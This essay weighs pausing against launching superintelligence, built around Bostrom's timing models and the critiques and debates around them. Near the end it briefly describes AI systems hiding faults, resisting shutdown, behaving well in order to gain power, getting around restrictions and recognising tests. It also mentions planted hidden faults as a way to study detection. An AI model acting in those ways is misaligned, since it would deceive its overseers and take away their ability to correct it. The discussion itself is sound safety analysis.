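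The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a more conditional delay: a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People who sign on these terms have an answer to the reversal test, because they say what would change their minds. But the ban might never end, since scientists may never agree about a system that nobody has built.

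### Risky surgery

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal heart disease. The status quo is already deadly, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might make that improvement possible.

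His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

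(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, when

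*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the threshold in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

A version of the double reversal test gives this comparison some support. Imagine people who already expect to live 1,400 years and learn that an asteroid has a 20% chance of killing them all. They can deflect it, but only by giving up the medicine that keeps them young, which would leave each of them 40 years to live. Some of them would probably keep the medicine and accept the risk. Anyone who would do that but would refuse an AI launch with a 20% risk today is choosing differently between the same two options, and may be attached to a short life because it is the one they have. But someone who wants humanity to continue can consistently deflect the asteroid and refuse the launch.

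### How long should people wait?

Waiting could make a launch safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and that safety research reduces this risk at a continuous rate *r* per year. Bostrom shows that the delay that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

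or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, the right moment comes when it reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk. But each person would also have about a 2% chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have saved them.

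| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% or less | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% or less | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% or less | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

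The delays are Bostrom's, except for the 31.4 years, which his table misprints as 14.3. The launch thresholds follow from his formula. Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly, and shorter when research makes fast progress. People gain little by waiting if research makes almost no progress, so in the model they should launch immediately despite a 50% chance of killing everyone if that risk falls by only 1% a year.

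That case is very sensitive to how people value the future. If they discount later years by 3% a year, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years, because centuries of extra life now count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is nothing again. If each extra year also matters a little less the more years a person already has, the best delay is 4.4 years. Bostrom stresses that most delays in his models are modest, but for someone deciding whether to accept an even chance of extinction, models that all look reasonable imply very different delays.

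The best time also depends on age and health. By the same formula, with risk falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48% risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom adds that if policy should give extra weight to the worst off, who tend to have less time left, superintelligence should come sooner.

### A pause at the last moment

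A more detailed model leads Bostrom to the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then perhaps pausing before putting it into wide use, because researchers can learn more about its safety once they can study the system itself.

In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready. If people could also shorten the five years before the system exists, the best plan would be to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

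That pause would roughly halve the risk, but on the same figures the launch would still have about a 20% chance of killing everyone, or about 26% if people had skipped the first five years. The burst of progress is an assumption that nobody can test yet. If the risk instead fell from 50% by a steady 10% a year, people should wait more than eight years.

In another version, people don't know a system's risk and learn about it from tests, which the system fails with a probability equal to that risk. They should then launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Delay has option value here because the test results can change the decision. But these tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass three in a row more than half the time.

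Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading company gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to last too long. But he observes that the lead is currently only a few months. A company therefore could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead, unless its competitors or their governments also agreed to pause.

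### Whose interests count?

These models take a person-affecting view, counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom says he would not endorse this view all things considered. He offers the paper as one part of a larger analysis that would also consider future generations, and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A reader objected that the simple model would also favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises. He had not called a 97% risk acceptable, and the model leaves out many things, including how the extra years are shared out.

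The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for his choice of which question to answer first, especially as politicians might take the answer literally. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar prediction when the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible. The prediction soon came true when *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed its summary of the paper with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

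Kulveit also objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, the world to go on and life to remain understandable. Bostrom answered that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives gives reasons both for and against delay, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He admitted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

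Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, was harsher, comparing the paper's approach to advising someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many others die. Bostrom replied that governments also do much more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future, and that philosophers often work out what a view implies without holding it. Habryka answered convincingly that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any, and that few politicians would be content for humanity to end as long as everyone now alive died happy.

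How long to delay depends heavily on how much weight future people get. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted them fully and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. That figure leaves out the risk that another disaster ends humanity during the delay. Suppose this risk is 0.1% a year, roughly in line with Ord's estimates, that a successful AI launch would remove it, and that the risk from AI itself starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if the launch waited about 29 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1%, whereas a delay of eight months would give people now alive the longest life expectancy.

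One reader of Bostrom's paper reran this case for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. They would wait 11 years, which would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%, and would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The argument for haste therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after they die. But at Bostrom's death rate, about half of the people now alive would die during the longer delay of 29 years.

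Other readers pointed out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the result. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the decision to wait depends partly on it. His models also assume that a successful launch benefits everyone and that the worst outcome is death. A launch could count as a success in the models and still be a disaster for most people if a few people kept the new medicine for themselves or used superintelligence to rule over everyone else.

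Häggström's most practical complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before superintelligence is launched, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, as a doctor might explain an operation to a patient. But the patient can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

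### The risks of standing still

A pause in AI development would not keep the rest of the world as it is. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* illustrates this with nuclear power and coal. It then argues that if AI stopped improving today, people would still use existing systems to spread disinformation and automate jobs, and would lose whatever help better systems could have given. The essay concludes only that both courses carry risks, not that going ahead is safer.

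Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving while nobody trained new systems, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and he allows that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring more money for safety research. His list is a reason to design a pause carefully, and perhaps to save it for later, but it doesn't show that pauses usually do more harm than good.

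The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett worries most about a pause that never ends. In 2023, he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Biologists lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA within months, but most bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

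Barnett expects a pause on AI to be hard to lift because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. The possible leap in ability when the pause ends would also grow with every year of waiting, making governments more reluctant to allow it. Bostrom adds that the people in charge might always be too healthy and comfortable to want to take the risk, so each new group of leaders could put off the launch again.

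A long pause would also be hard to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about ten years. Governments would have to monitor ever more closely who was using computers and what they were publishing, which he fears could lead to a global police state. His critics replied that countries would abandon the pause before accepting a police state. That seems likely, and it also weakens the fear that a pause would last for ever. If every country has a strong incentive to break the agreement, the pause is more likely to end too soon.

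A permanent pause could meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe if humanity never fulfilled its potential without advanced AI. But people can lift a pause as long as they survive, whereas extinction is permanent. If the chance of lifting the pause were only 2% each year, it would last 50 years on average, which would be a terrible loss to those who died waiting but a small one in the history of the species. For anyone who cares about future generations, a mistaken pause is therefore much easier to correct than a mistaken launch, unless another disaster strikes first or the pause leads to a lasting tyranny.

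Another option is to prepare now for a possible pause later. The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that having the option to slow AI down in the future would be "extremely valuable". Governments could prepare by tracking the largest collections of AI chips and agreeing in advance on how to check one another. These preparations would cost little if they were never used, but without them even Bostrom's brief pause might be impossible.

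### Is AI a normal technology?

These arguments all assume that AI could cause an irreversible disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is so different from earlier technologies. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, as in hospitals, which would give people time to find its faults in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. For example, a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail at ordinary office work long before anyone let it run a power grid.

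Some people would respond to the risk of unrecoverable loss by putting less effort into restricting access to powerful AI and more into helping society withstand attacks and accidents. Hospitals, banks and power companies could improve their defences whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. Restricting AI to a few companies could leave everyone dependent on those companies handling it safely.

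Normal technologies can still do enormous harm, as lead and asbestos did for most of a century. But people always survived to discover the harm and stop it, though we could only have records of disasters that somebody survived. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could take away this chance to correct mistakes. Unlike a threshing machine, a capable enough AI system might hide its faults from its owner and prevent anyone from destroying it. It might also behave well in every minor job because that was the best way to get a major one.

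The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make sure AI systems have the right aims, and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagree, mainly about how soon AI this capable will exist and how quickly people will hand it power. Since then, AI has become far more capable, and the companies that build it have been quick to use it in their own work. Slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection against what happens inside those companies.

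The evidence from late 2026 on whether people can notice and correct faults in AI systems is mixed. Developers have caught their own systems getting around restrictions, published what happened, and tightened their controls. Outside testers have found gaps in how a company monitored its systems, and the company has closed some of them. People normally make technologies safer this way, and the harm so far has been small enough to allow this.

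But developers took months to notice some of these incidents. Newer systems can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers lose one of the best ways to see what a system is doing. Many systems now suspect when they are in a test, which makes their good behaviour there weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Supervision is getting harder in these respects just as mistakes are becoming more serious. Safety methods are improving too, but nobody has shown that they are improving faster.

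This matters for Bostrom's plan as well, because a short pause at the end is only useful if researchers can learn a lot about a finished system in a few months. They can partly test this beforehand by training a hidden fault into a system and asking a second team that doesn't know what it is to find it. If such teams still found most of the faults as systems grew more capable, that would be a good case for moving quickly and pausing late, but if they found fewer each year, that would be a reason to slow down before the systems became too powerful to correct.
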